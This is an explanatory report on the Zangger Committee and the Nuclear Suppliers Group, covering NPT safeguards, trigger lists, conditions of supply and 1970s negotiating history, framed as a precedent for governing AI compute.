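# The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group: what nuclear export controls prevented, what they did not, and what this implies for governing AI compute

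## What a nuclear weapon needs, and why suppliers try to control it

The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) are two informal groups of governments whose members apply common conditions to their exports of nuclear material, plant and equipment. The Zangger Committee began work in 1971 under a Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger, according to *Zangger Committee (ZAC)*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The NSG was formed after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Both groups are voluntary, and neither has a court or penalties for members that break the rules. Their members want countries to be able to buy what they need for nuclear power and research without the same goods ending up in weapons programmes. People who want governments to control the specialised chips behind AI models now cite the two groups as a precedent.

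### Fissile material and the two routes to it

Every nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The usual fissile materials are highly enriched uranium and plutonium (Friess, Kütt and colleagues, *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*). Wood, Glaser and Kemp call producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a weapon (*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, 2008).

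Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb depends on. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A government that wants either material in quantity has to build an industry to produce it or find a supplier willing to sell it one.

The uranium route to a weapon is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in many small steps. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent. A weapon needs a far higher share, but the same kind of machine can produce both. That machine is now almost always the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium in gaseous form at very high speed.

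The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, which is dangerously radioactive. Reprocessing, the chemical separation of the plutonium, therefore requires a heavily shielded plant. It also yields little for the effort, because plutonium makes up about 1% of the used fuel from the most common type of power reactor (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

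Few countries have either kind of plant. Kristensen and Korda list significant enrichment facilities in 14 states, but only 11 had one operating in 2025. Argentina's plant shows no sign of production, Japan's was idle, and the condition of Iran's is uncertain after Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 and early 2026. They list reprocessing plants in ten states, but Britain has shut its plants down and Japan has yet to start its own, which leaves eight.

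Large stocks of the material already exist. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. But states with nuclear weapons hold nearly all the uranium, and about 1,100 tonnes of it is in weapons or available for them. States without nuclear weapons have some 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and own about 47 tonnes of plutonium, almost all of it Japan's, and international inspectors monitor both. For a country starting from nothing, the scarce thing is therefore access to the plants that make the material.

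A weapons programme needs far less enrichment capacity than a power programme, which makes it harder to police. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, Pakistan's military enrichment plant at Kahuta has less than 1% of the capacity of the commercial plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. Wood and colleagues write that a centrifuge plant just large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, acknowledged in its 1968 safeguards document (reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026) that peaceful nuclear technology is "closely coupled" with the technology for making weapons material.

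### Which inputs suppliers can control

Some of the inputs for the two routes are made for nuclear use, and the rest are dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial customers but can also help a weapons programme.

| Input | Route | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Both | Almost entirely nuclear, with small uses elsewhere |
| Enrichment plant and its components | Uranium | Made for nuclear use |
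| Reactors and their main components | Plutonium | Made for nuclear use |
| Heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium | Plutonium | Mainly nuclear |
| Reprocessing plant and its components | Plutonium | Made for nuclear use |
| Special metals, such as high-strength alloys | Both | Mostly dual-use |
| Precision machine tools | Both | Dual-use |

The Trigger List covers nuclear items whose export triggers a requirement for inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Zangger Committee* gives reactors, enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and their components as examples. Such goods have few makers and few innocent buyers. An order for a reprocessing plant therefore needs explaining, while an order for a machine tool usually does not, since a car-parts factory might place the same one.

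The line between the two kinds shifts, and governments disagree about where to draw it. Some reactors use graphite, for example, but steelmakers also buy it in large quantities. According to NTI, the Zangger Committee was still discussing how to control graphite in 2003, when the United States proposed changing its entry on the list. In 1994, the members also had to modify the entry on reactor coolant pumps.

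*Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, argued from cases like these that steps which are relatively easy, or which rely on widely available know-how and equipment, are poor candidates for control. It added that the more uses a dual-use product has outside weapons, the more those uses determine whether a control is workable and how much it burdens everyone else. By that test, fissile material production is among the best targets for control in weapons technology, and general-purpose workshop equipment is a poor one.

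### The treaty bargain

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that there would be 15 to 20 nuclear powers by 1975 (US Department of Energy, 2021). In 2026 there are nine. The difference does not by itself show that export controls worked, because many governments that could have built weapons may never have wanted them, and others had an ally's protection or came under an ally's pressure.

Suppliers also had the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and everyone else. Four of its articles set out the bargain between the two groups. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

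Under Article II, the states without weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV gives them an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise from all parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Under Article VI, the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

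Under Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, parties may not supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing it, for peaceful purposes to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Both supplier groups derive their authority from this provision, directly or indirectly, but it does not cover dual-use goods.

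The treaty does not settle how far a supplier may go in restricting exports. If a member in good standing asks to buy an enrichment plant, the supplier can argue that it must not help anyone towards a weapon, and the buyer can answer that Article IV promised cooperation. Wood and colleagues found that many states which oppose nuclear weapons also oppose the control system, which they regard as unfair because the original weapon states have not disarmed and the help with peaceful technology has fallen short. Some governments have presented their centrifuge programmes as a protest. Article X also lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

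### Safeguards, item by item or across a whole country

Exporters checked on their customers before any treaty required it. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how the practice developed after governments at the United Nations failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946. States that sold reactors and nuclear material asked each buyer to declare that it would use them only for peaceful purposes, and some sent their own inspectors. The IAEA gradually took over this work. Its first procedures, in 1959, covered a research reactor in Japan that ran on Canadian uranium.

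Those early arrangements were item-specific, meaning that inspectors had rights only over the things on an agreed list and the material that passed through them. If a country imported one reactor and built another by itself with its own uranium, inspectors could visit the imported reactor and follow its fuel, but they had no right to inspect the other. The country broke no rule by keeping the second reactor secret.

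Full-scope safeguards, which the IAEA now calls "comprehensive", close that gap in principle. They apply to all of a country's nuclear material in peaceful use, whether the country bought or produced it, so both reactors would come under inspection. Mexico accepted the first agreement of this kind in 1968, and the NPT made such agreements the standard for every member without nuclear weapons. As an exception, a state may make separate arrangements for material that fuels a submarine, because the treaty forbids nuclear explosives but not every military use. Item-specific agreements remain in force in India, Israel and Pakistan, three nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, according to the IAEA's *Legally bound*.

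In practice, safeguards resemble an audit. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them. Inspectors check those accounts, measure and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. During 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, operated nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

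Safeguards do not physically stop anybody. Their official aim, set out in the model agreement that the IAEA published in 1972, is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Governments are then responsible for stopping the culprit. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had similarly declared in November 1945, in a Statement that Carlson and colleagues quote, that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee against weapons production by a nation bent on aggression.

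Full-scope agreements also had a weakness, in that inspectors concentrated on the material a state had declared. This became obvious only after twenty years, when Iraq, which had a full-scope agreement, was found in 1991 to have run a clandestine weapons programme. The discovery led the IAEA to conclude that it had to look for undeclared material and activities too. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader information and wider access. By 30 June 2025, by the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol.

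Inspectors can lose track of nuclear material when a government denies them access, as happened in Iran. Britain, France, Germany and the United States said in a joint statement in June 2026 that inspectors had been unable for a year to verify 440 kg of Iranian highly enriched uranium (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). Iran is still a party to the NPT. The inspectors know roughly how much material there was, which is very useful, but they don't know where it is now.

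### The logic of controlling inputs

An exporter can set terms only while the buyer has no better option. The input must therefore be necessary, or the buyer will design around it, and scarce, or the buyer will go to another supplier. It must also be traceable, because a promise of peaceful use is worth little if nobody can check where the goods went. Where all three hold, suppliers can attach a condition of supply, a requirement that the buyer's government must accept before the export goes ahead.

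A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, but the material's scarcity and traceability are matters of degree and can decline. Large reactors and the older type of enrichment plant are hard to hide, but a centrifuge plant uses little electricity and can sit in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Wood and colleagues therefore doubt that inspectors could find one without already knowing where to look.

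A buyer who dislikes the suppliers' terms can get around them in three ways. The first is supplier defection, in which a government sells what the shared rules or its own commitments would forbid. One such seller may be enough, which is why suppliers care so much about acting together. The second is smuggling, which uses false declarations or middlemen to get controlled goods out of countries whose governments never agreed to the sale. It works best for dual-use items. The third is home production, which is slow and requires skilled people, though how hard it is to build centrifuges at home is disputed.

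High cost alone will not deter a government from enriching uranium at home. Wood and colleagues calculated that even if enrichment at a national plant cost three times the market rate, the final cost of nuclear electricity would rise by less than 10%. A government can describe the extra cost as insurance against a fuel cut-off, and may well be sincere.

The Office of Technology Assessment told Congress in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) that export controls cannot completely block a weapons programme, but they make one harder and more expensive to carry out and can buy time for other measures to work. These are three ways controls can succeed, and safeguards and procurement records suggest a fourth.

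- Preventing: a state never gets the weapon, and the missing input is the reason. This is the hardest claim to prove, because a government that gives up usually has several reasons at once.
- Delaying: the state gets there later than it would have done. Years gained are valuable if diplomacy, a change of government or a change of mind can fill them.
- Raising cost: the programme consumes more money and more skilled people, or settles for worse technology. A determined government may simply pay.
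- Revealing: a refused order, an intercepted shipment or a discrepancy in the accounts tells other governments that a programme exists.

The four can conflict. A refusal may delay a programme by years but also push it into domestic production that no exporter or inspector knows about. A sale under safeguards has roughly the opposite effect, since it gives inspectors access to the plant while the buyer's engineers learn how to run it.

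## What the Zangger Committee and Nuclear Suppliers Group rules require

The IAEA publishes the rules of both groups as information circulars, in the INFCIRC/209 series for the Zangger Committee and INFCIRC/254 for the NSG. The rules are not the IAEA's own; governments write to the agency to announce how they intend to act, and it circulates their letters to its members. Companies have to follow the rules only because each government then writes them into its own export law.

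### The phrase the treaty does not define

The NPT does not define "especially designed or prepared", the phrase in Article III.2 that determines which equipment needs safeguards. Two governments acting in good faith could disagree about whether a valve was built for a centrifuge plant or is an ordinary valve that the plant happens to use. The government with the narrower reading would win the order, because it could allow the sale without safeguards. The fifteen supplier governments that began meeting in Vienna in 1971 therefore had commercial as well as security concerns. They wanted a shared definition and shared procedures "on a basis of fair commercial competition", according to the Zangger Committee's (2026) working paper for the 2026 NPT Review Conference.

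The Zangger Committee's members reached agreement in 1972 and set it out in two memoranda, which most of them sent to the IAEA in identical letters in 1974. Memorandum A covers nuclear material, meaning natural and depleted uranium, thorium, plutonium, and uranium enriched to any level, which includes ordinary reactor fuel. Memorandum B covers reactors, plants for enrichment, reprocessing and related steps, the components made for them, and non-nuclear materials such as heavy water. The two memoranda together are called the Trigger List.

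An annex describes the items in Memorandum B by their function. The version in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990) exempts very small reactors designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. A note withdraws the exemption from any reactor that could reasonably be modified to make significantly more. Each government also reserved the right to "exercise discretion" in interpreting the procedures and to control further items. The annex gave suppliers a shared text to refer to when they disagreed, but they could still interpret the same entry differently.

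### Three conditions of supply

The Zangger Committee's conditions apply when a member exports a listed item to a state that has no nuclear weapons and has not joined the NPT.

- The buyer's government must accept that the material supplied, or any material that the supplied equipment helps to make or process, will not go into nuclear explosives.
- The IAEA must have a safeguards agreement that covers the export and that material. The exporting government has to satisfy itself of this before it authorises the sale.
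- The buyer may not re-export the item to another such state unless that state accepts safeguards on it.

These conditions largely do not apply to treaty members without nuclear weapons, because those states have already accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In the 1970s, the states outside the treaty included India, Pakistan, Israel, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil.

The Zangger conditions had a large gap for those buyers. They require only item-specific safeguards, so a supplier could comply fully while selling an inspected reactor to a country that had an uninspected one of its own.

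The members monitor this trade by exchanging confidential returns each April on their exports and licences to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026).

### How the Trigger List grew

The Zangger Committee has revised the list repeatedly, always by consensus. Its working paper gives the sequence, of which these are the main steps.

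| Date | Change to the Trigger List |
|---|---|
| September 1974 | The IAEA publishes the first version, INFCIRC/209 |
| December 1978 | Heavy water plants and a few specific items of enrichment equipment |
| February 1984 | More detail on gas centrifuges |
| August 1985 | More detail on reprocessing |
| February 1990 | Equipment for gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method |
| April 1994 | The largest expansion of the enrichment section, with equipment for laser, electromagnetic and other methods |
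| March 2000 | Uranium conversion, the chemical step before enrichment |
| February 2008 | Valves made for centrifuge plants |
| February 2020 | Nuclear-grade graphite comes off the list if it is not for reactors (Rev.5) |
| November 2025 | Clarification that heavy water and deuterium count only if they are for reactors (Rev.6) |

Updates to the list tend to come after the technology has developed. The 1984 revision took account of the previous ten years of developments in centrifuges. The list did not include equipment for electromagnetic separation until 1994, three years after inspectors discovered that Iraq had been using the method.

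The two latest changes narrow the list instead. They reduce paperwork for industrial buyers of graphite and deuterium, but they also make the control depend on the buyer's intended use, which an exporting government cannot determine from the goods themselves.

Rev.6 is the current text. The Zangger Committee has 39 members, all of which are parties to the NPT and can supply items on the list.

### Part 1 of the NSG guidelines: goods made for nuclear use

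The NSG began with seven governments in London in 1975 and published its first guidelines in 1978. It barely changed them until 1992, when it adopted much stronger rules. The guidelines now have two parts.

Part 1 has its own Trigger List, close to the Zangger Committee's, but its rules go further. They cover technology, including designs and software, as well as hardware. This fills a gap in the treaty, because Article III.2 does not cover design information for a reactor, as Tropepi (2026) told the 2026 Review Conference in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of the Chair*. Part 1 also applies to exports to every state without nuclear weapons, including treaty members and the NSG's own members, most of which import much of what they need.

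A supplier must first obtain formal assurances from the buyer's government, not just from the company that placed the order. The government promises that the goods will not contribute to a nuclear explosive, accepts standards for protecting nuclear material against theft, and agrees that anyone who later receives the goods will give the same assurances. It may not pass the most sensitive items, such as enrichment equipment and weapons-usable material, to a third country without the original supplier's consent.

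At their 1992 meeting in Warsaw, NSG members agreed to sell Trigger List items to a state without nuclear weapons only if it has full-scope safeguards. This is the central condition of supply, and it closed the gap in the Zangger conditions.

NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists exceptions for contracts signed by 3 April 1992 and, in exceptional cases, for supplies essential to the safe operation of an existing plant. In 2008 the members also exempted India.

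In 1994 the NSG added the Non-Proliferation Principle, which says that a supplier should authorise an export only when satisfied that it will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer meets every other condition. After Iraq, the members no longer took treaty membership as sufficient evidence of a government's intentions. The principle depends on judgement, so two suppliers with different intelligence or interests can apply it differently.

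### Enrichment and reprocessing

From 1978 the guidelines asked suppliers to exercise restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants, which left each supplier to decide how much. In 2011 the NSG replaced this general advice with criteria that a buyer must meet. Its government must:

- belong to the NPT and comply fully with it;
- have full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force, or for the time being a regional inspection arrangement that the IAEA's board has approved;
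- not be the subject of an unresolved IAEA finding that it has breached its safeguards agreement;
- follow the NSG guidelines and run effective export controls of its own;
- conclude an agreement with the supplier's government that covers non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and re-export;
- commit itself to standards of physical protection and nuclear safety.

The alternative to the Additional Protocol accommodated Argentina and Brazil, two NSG members that had not accepted the protocol and that inspect each other through a joint agency.

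Even when a buyer qualifies, suppliers of established enrichment technology should avoid handing over the knowledge needed to design and manufacture the machines, and should provide the plant on terms that prevent the buyer from copying it. Under this arrangement, which the industry calls a "black box", the customer runs the plant but does not learn how to build another. Suppliers should also seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20%.

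The black-box condition is the rule that most directly addresses domestic production. If a government breaks its promise about how it will use a plant it bought, inspectors will probably notice. But if its engineers have learned how to make the machines, it can build a second plant at a site inspectors have never visited.

The NSG reviews the enrichment provisions as technology and business practice change. In 2024, members endorsed the results of the latest five-year review, which, according to Tropepi, called for no change to these arrangements.

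### Part 2: dual-use items, denials and the catch-all

Part 2 covers dual-use items, which the Zangger Committee cannot control because they are not especially designed for nuclear use. The NSG adopted Part 2 in 1992, after Iraq had bought uncontrolled industrial goods and used them to make controlled ones. The first list had 67 categories by NTI's count.

The NSG's Trigger List is illustrative, so it may cover a component designed for an enrichment plant even if no entry describes it. Its dual-use list is definitive, with a technical description of each item, and includes only goods that the NSG considers "significant" and "controllable". A broad description of machine tools or pumps would cover much of ordinary manufacturing.

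Under the dual-use rule, a supplier should not send a listed item to a nuclear explosive programme, to nuclear plants outside safeguards, or anywhere with an unacceptable risk that it will end up in either. Full-scope safeguards are a factor in that decision, rather than a fixed condition of supply as they are under Part 1.

Two further devices support the list. One is the denial notice, which tells the other members that a government has refused an export. If the buyer tries another member country, the government there should consult the one that refused before approving the same kind of sale. Officials call this the no-undercut practice. Buyers gain somewhat less from shopping around, and a government can refuse a sale with less fear that a competitor will quietly take the business. But the practice requires only consultation, so the second government may still grant the licence if it disagrees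 with the first one's reasons.

The other device is the catch-all, which the NSG adopted in 2004. A careful buyer can learn from a fixed list exactly which products need no licence. Catch-all powers let a government control an unlisted nuclear-related item if it is, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme. They depend on someone, usually the exporter or an intelligence service, having grounds for suspicion.

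### Two orders, from application to decision

Suppose a manufacturer in an NSG country receives two orders from a country without nuclear weapons. An electricity company wants a pressure vessel, the steel container that holds a reactor's core, and a car-parts factory wants a precision machine tool. In both cases the manufacturer applies to its own government for a licence. The NSG as a group never sees the applications and plays no part in deciding them.

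The licensing officer handling the pressure vessel finds it on the Trigger List, so Part 1 applies. The officer then checks whether the buyer's country has full-scope safeguards in force. If it does not, and none of the narrow exceptions applies, the officer refuses the application, even if the electricity company is reputable.

If it does, the buyer's ministry must promise the exporting government peaceful use, adequate protection of the site, and control over any later transfer. To make those promises honestly, the ministry has to know that its safeguards agreement will cover the new reactor, that its guards meet the agreed standard, and that its own law lets it stop a re-export. The exporting government reviews the assurances and then applies the Non-Proliferation Principle, under which it might still refuse if, for instance, intelligence suggested that the same ministry was hiding a reprocessing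 plant.

If the licence is granted and the vessel delivered, IAEA inspectors will track the nuclear material in the reactor for as long as the safeguards agreement lasts.

For the machine tool, the officer compares its performance with the thresholds in the dual-use list. If it falls below them, it needs no licence unless there is reason to invoke the catch-all. If it meets them, the factory must state how and where it will use the machine, and give an assurance that neither the machine nor a copy of it will be used for a nuclear explosive programme or an unsafeguarded plant.

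The officer then has to decide whether to believe this. Does a car-parts factory need a tool this precise? Has the buyer, or anyone behind it, obtained goods by deception before? Does the country have nuclear plants that inspectors cannot visit? The officer also checks for denial notices and, if another member has refused a similar sale, has to ask that government why.

If the government refuses the export, it sends a denial notice to the other members. If it approves, the machine goes to a factory that the IAEA has no routine reason to enter, because the factory holds no nuclear material. The exporting government can ask to make its own visit, but the guidelines provide no inspectors. Most of the effort therefore has to go into the decision before shipment, and a convincing false statement does far more damage here than it would in the sale of the pressure vessel.

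The buyer's government has a smaller part in the second case as well. It might not even know about the order.

### Membership, consensus and legal force

The NSG has 48 members, which it calls participating governments. Unlike the Zangger Committee, it does not explicitly require NPT membership. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the NSG's latest account of itself, instead lists factors to consider when admitting members: the ability to supply controlled goods, a working export-law system, adherence to the guidelines, and compliance with the NPT or an equivalent treaty. China and others have invoked the NPT to oppose India's admission.

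Both groups make decisions by consensus. In the NSG, governments as politically different as those of Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States must all accept a change before it takes effect. This keeps every important supplier in the arrangement, but it also gives each of them a veto over improvements.

The NSG has no formal secretariat and no general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents, the United States maintains the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website.

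Even an agreed change does not reach every exporter at once. The NSG publishes amendments to its lists each year but sends them to the IAEA for formal publication only every three years. According to a presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), each government can choose which date to follow. Exporters in two member countries can therefore work from different lists for a couple of years without either government breaking a rule.

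Neither group's guidelines are legally binding. The Zangger Committee's own history, reprinted by the NPT Briefing Book, describes its understandings as having "no status in international law". National law can still make the guidelines binding on companies. The South African government, for example, copied the NSG's full dual-use list into a national schedule of controlled goods and required permits for them. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* explains that controlled goods may not leave the European Union's customs territory without an export authorisation. Compliance therefore depends on each government. If a government licenses a sale that the guidelines forbid, the exporter has a valid licence, and the other members can only complain or retaliate individually.

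Neither group has inspectors to check how members make licensing decisions. In 2005 the NSG agreed on a procedure that could lead members to suspend nuclear transfers to a country in breach of its safeguards agreement, with each member deciding for itself. There is no equivalent penalty for suppliers.

Governments outside the groups have no obligation to follow their rules. Some announce that they will follow the NSG guidelines anyway, but neither the group nor its members verify that they do. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have effective export controls, but it does not require them to adopt the NSG's lists or refuse the same customers as NSG members.

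The rules do not cover parts that a country makes from its own materials on its own machines, because there is no export to license. Export controls can cover a foreign machine that helps to make a centrifuge part, and the black-box condition can limit what a buyer learns.

### The charge that suppliers withhold what Article IV promises

Many governments outside the NSG complain instead that they never agreed to let a group of exporters decide how much of the technology promised in Article IV they should get. The IAEA circular acknowledges the concern that the NSG has tried to deprive states of the benefits of nuclear technology and has imposed requirements on countries that had no part in writing them.

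The suppliers reply that controls make the trade possible, because no responsible government would sell reactors if it expected them to be used to make bombs. They say they have refused listed goods to few NPT members, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. The NSG's dual-use guidelines also state that they are not meant to obstruct cooperation that does not help an unsafeguarded programme or a nuclear explosive.

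The claim about refusals may well be right, but outsiders have to take it largely on trust because the NSG keeps its discussions confidential and gives no figures to support it. A count of refusals would also miss orders that were never placed because the buyers knew they would be refused. This matters most for enrichment plants, which very few countries have ever been able to buy.

The requirement for full-scope safeguards is harder to describe as a rule that exporters imposed on everyone else. A committee of the 1990 Review Conference recommended it before the NSG adopted it, and in 1995 the treaty's members as a whole endorsed it for new supply arrangements.

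The 2011 criteria do not have the same support. They include an Additional Protocol, which the treaty does not require, so a member can meet all its treaty obligations and still not qualify. A member that does qualify may receive a plant whose technology it is not allowed to learn. The suppliers have a strong security argument for this, since a copied plant could produce weapons material, but the critics are right that the criteria require more than the original bargain did.

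### Export controls at the 2026 Review Conference

NPT members have never fully agreed on how strongly to endorse the supplier groups. In 1990 a committee of the Review Conference mentioned the Zangger Committee by name, urged all states to adopt its requirements, and asked it not to hamper peaceful nuclear energy. The 2000 final document referred to the Zangger Committee's work only indirectly, and in 2010 the members encouraged states to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" without naming either group. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. In 2022 the chair of the relevant committee welcomed wider adherence to such guidelines in her own report, and also called for removing undue constraints on nuclear trade.

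The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, again took up export controls in Main Committee II. The suppliers explained the existing rules and proposed no new ones. All 39 Zangger members, including Russia and Ukraine, put their names to the working paper on the Trigger List and its conditions. Tropepi, speaking for the NSG's Argentine chair, stressed that the guidelines are voluntary and presented them as supporting the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The two groups also held a joint side event on 15 May, where the NSG told delegates that its aims included permitting "the maximum amount of legitimate nuclear and dual-use commerce".

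The latest plenary described in the NSG's May 2026 account took place in Cape Town in 2025, the group's fiftieth year. The meeting was mostly technical. Members finished revising their advice on transfers of knowledge, such as designs sent electronically, and on compliance systems inside companies. They adjusted the dual-use entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by letting it expand, to match the machines' actual operating temperatures. They also held an outreach session for African governments that apply the guidelines or are considering doing so.

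The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists several long-term challenges for the group, including the admission of new members, the interpretation of the guidelines, and the sharing of information among members and with the IAEA. Information sharing directly affects enforcement because a refused order may be the first sign of a secret programme. NSG members tell each other about the orders they refuse, but the IAEA, which has to look for such programmes, is not a member.

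## What the diplomatic archives show: how the rules were made and what they left out, 1974 to 1992

The supplier rules took about twenty years to negotiate, and the officials who negotiated them knew about the biggest gaps early. Many of their telegrams and minutes are now open to historians. In the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a team led by the historian William Burr collects American records on the founding of the NSG and comments on them. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses mainly British files to argue that the NSG became a working system only in the early 1990s.

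### A reactor without safeguards

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS. The deal included no safeguards, partly because the IAEA did not exist yet. The United States supplied India with heavy water.

When India began looking for a power reactor as well, American officials brought the main Western exporters together for the first time. This Western Suppliers Group met in secret during the 1960s. Stewart credits it with building a shared understanding of the problem, but it produced no common controls, and France in particular insisted on deciding sales case by case.

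The Zangger Committee, which followed in 1971, agreed on a short list. British officials worked to keep it as short as possible, according to the summary of a Foreign Office file, *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023). It covered complete reactors and components that were easy to identify and essential to a reactor's operation, but not coolant pumps or the casks that carry used fuel. The Soviet Union negotiated over the list from outside the committee. In early 1973 its diplomats gave the Americans a list of their own and asked for additions, but did not plan to attend the committee's next meeting (*Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200*).

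France's absence was more serious. It exported nuclear plants and equipment, had refused to sign the NPT, and would not join a committee whose authority came from that treaty. In March 1974 an American interagency report, *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235*, warned that other suppliers might stop following the Zangger rules if they expected France to sell the same goods without safeguards. It proposed talks among suppliers on enrichment and reprocessing technology.

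India exploded its device eight weeks later, on 18 May 1974, with plutonium from the Canadian reactor. American officials had already identified the problem and proposed much the same remedy as the NSG, although the NSG is usually described as a response to the test. The test did give the idea high-level support it had lacked. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

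### A small meeting on French terms

Kissinger decided to go ahead at a staff meeting on 2 August 1974. He did not want the United States to take on the problem alone, and argued that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened America. His advisers offered him either a large public conference or a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states. He chose the smaller meeting, probably because a handful of governments could agree more easily.

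The seven governments were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter, but it could become one, and it had helped sponsor the NPT.

The American invitation set out five provisional aims:

- nuclear cooperation with states without nuclear weapons only under agreements on peaceful use;
- nuclear supply only under IAEA safeguards, which would also have to cover the material that the supplied plant produced;
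- special restraint in supplying weapons-grade material and enrichment or reprocessing technology;
- physical protection of material and plants;
- possible stringent conditions on sensitive exports to regions where they would add to the risk of conflict.

French officials objected to several of these. They did not want to join what looked like a cartel of nuclear "haves", and they feared that the others would outvote or isolate them. They also said from the start that France would not agree to any institution that formalised the results. But the Americans could not leave France out, because West Germany would attend only if France did, and Japan was unlikely to come without France. Meanwhile, American intelligence suggested that France was already signing new export contracts, probably with Pakistan and South Korea.

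President Ford raised the matter with the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in December 1974. France wanted assurances that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be informal and confidential. Kissinger gave these assurances in April 1975, and the suppliers met in London that month.

These assurances persuaded France to take part, but they also limited what the group could do. Because decisions required consensus, the rules could be no stricter than the most reluctant member would accept. The American negotiator George Vest accepted this as the nature of such talks. The promise about existing contracts kept two of the most worrying sales outside the group's rules: a French reprocessing plant for Pakistan and a West German package of nuclear technology for Brazil. Governments would have to argue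 about those sales bilaterally.

### The dispute over full-scope safeguards

All seven governments accepted that a nuclear export should carry safeguards. They disagreed about whether the buyer should also have to open the rest of its nuclear programme to inspection. Canada pressed hardest for this requirement, known as full-scope safeguards. Before the September 1975 meeting, British officials counted four of the seven in favour and thought two more would agree if France did.

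France refused. Its officials argued that such a condition would impose NPT obligations on countries that had chosen not to join the treaty, and France was itself outside it. They were willing to harmonise export rules so that no supplier gained a commercial advantage from laxer ones, but they did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, through which Western allies could veto each other's exports to the Soviet bloc.

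The British looked for a compromise in "contamination", their term for the idea that any facility through which safeguarded material passed would come under safeguards. If a country sent fuel from an imported reactor to its own reprocessing plant, the plant would become subject to inspection. This might have spread inspection widely without mentioning the NPT, though a country could still have avoided it by keeping its imported and domestic operations apart. French officials said that a narrower version, with safeguards on whatever an exported facility produced, would achieve practically the same result as the Canadian proposal. That would not have been true for a country with its own separate programme.

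Kissinger did not press the point, because he did not want to lose France, and the Canadians gave way. In October, Pierre Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, complained to Kissinger about the "crass business interests" that treated proliferation as insoluble and wanted to proceed with sales.

Trudeau's remark raises the question of whether French policy was about principle or sales. It was probably about both, but historians know the French position mainly from British and American records of what French diplomats said. A French law of 2008 effectively closed the country's own nuclear records indefinitely.

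### From the 1975 guidelines to publication

The suppliers finished their guidelines in November 1975. The guidelines already contained the main assurances that Part 1 requires today and the 20% limit for exported enrichment plants. However, they asked for safeguards only on the items supplied. The suppliers promised only restraint on enrichment and reprocessing exports in general. The Americans had proposed requiring suppliers to help run any such plant they sold, but strong opposition reduced this to a recommendation.

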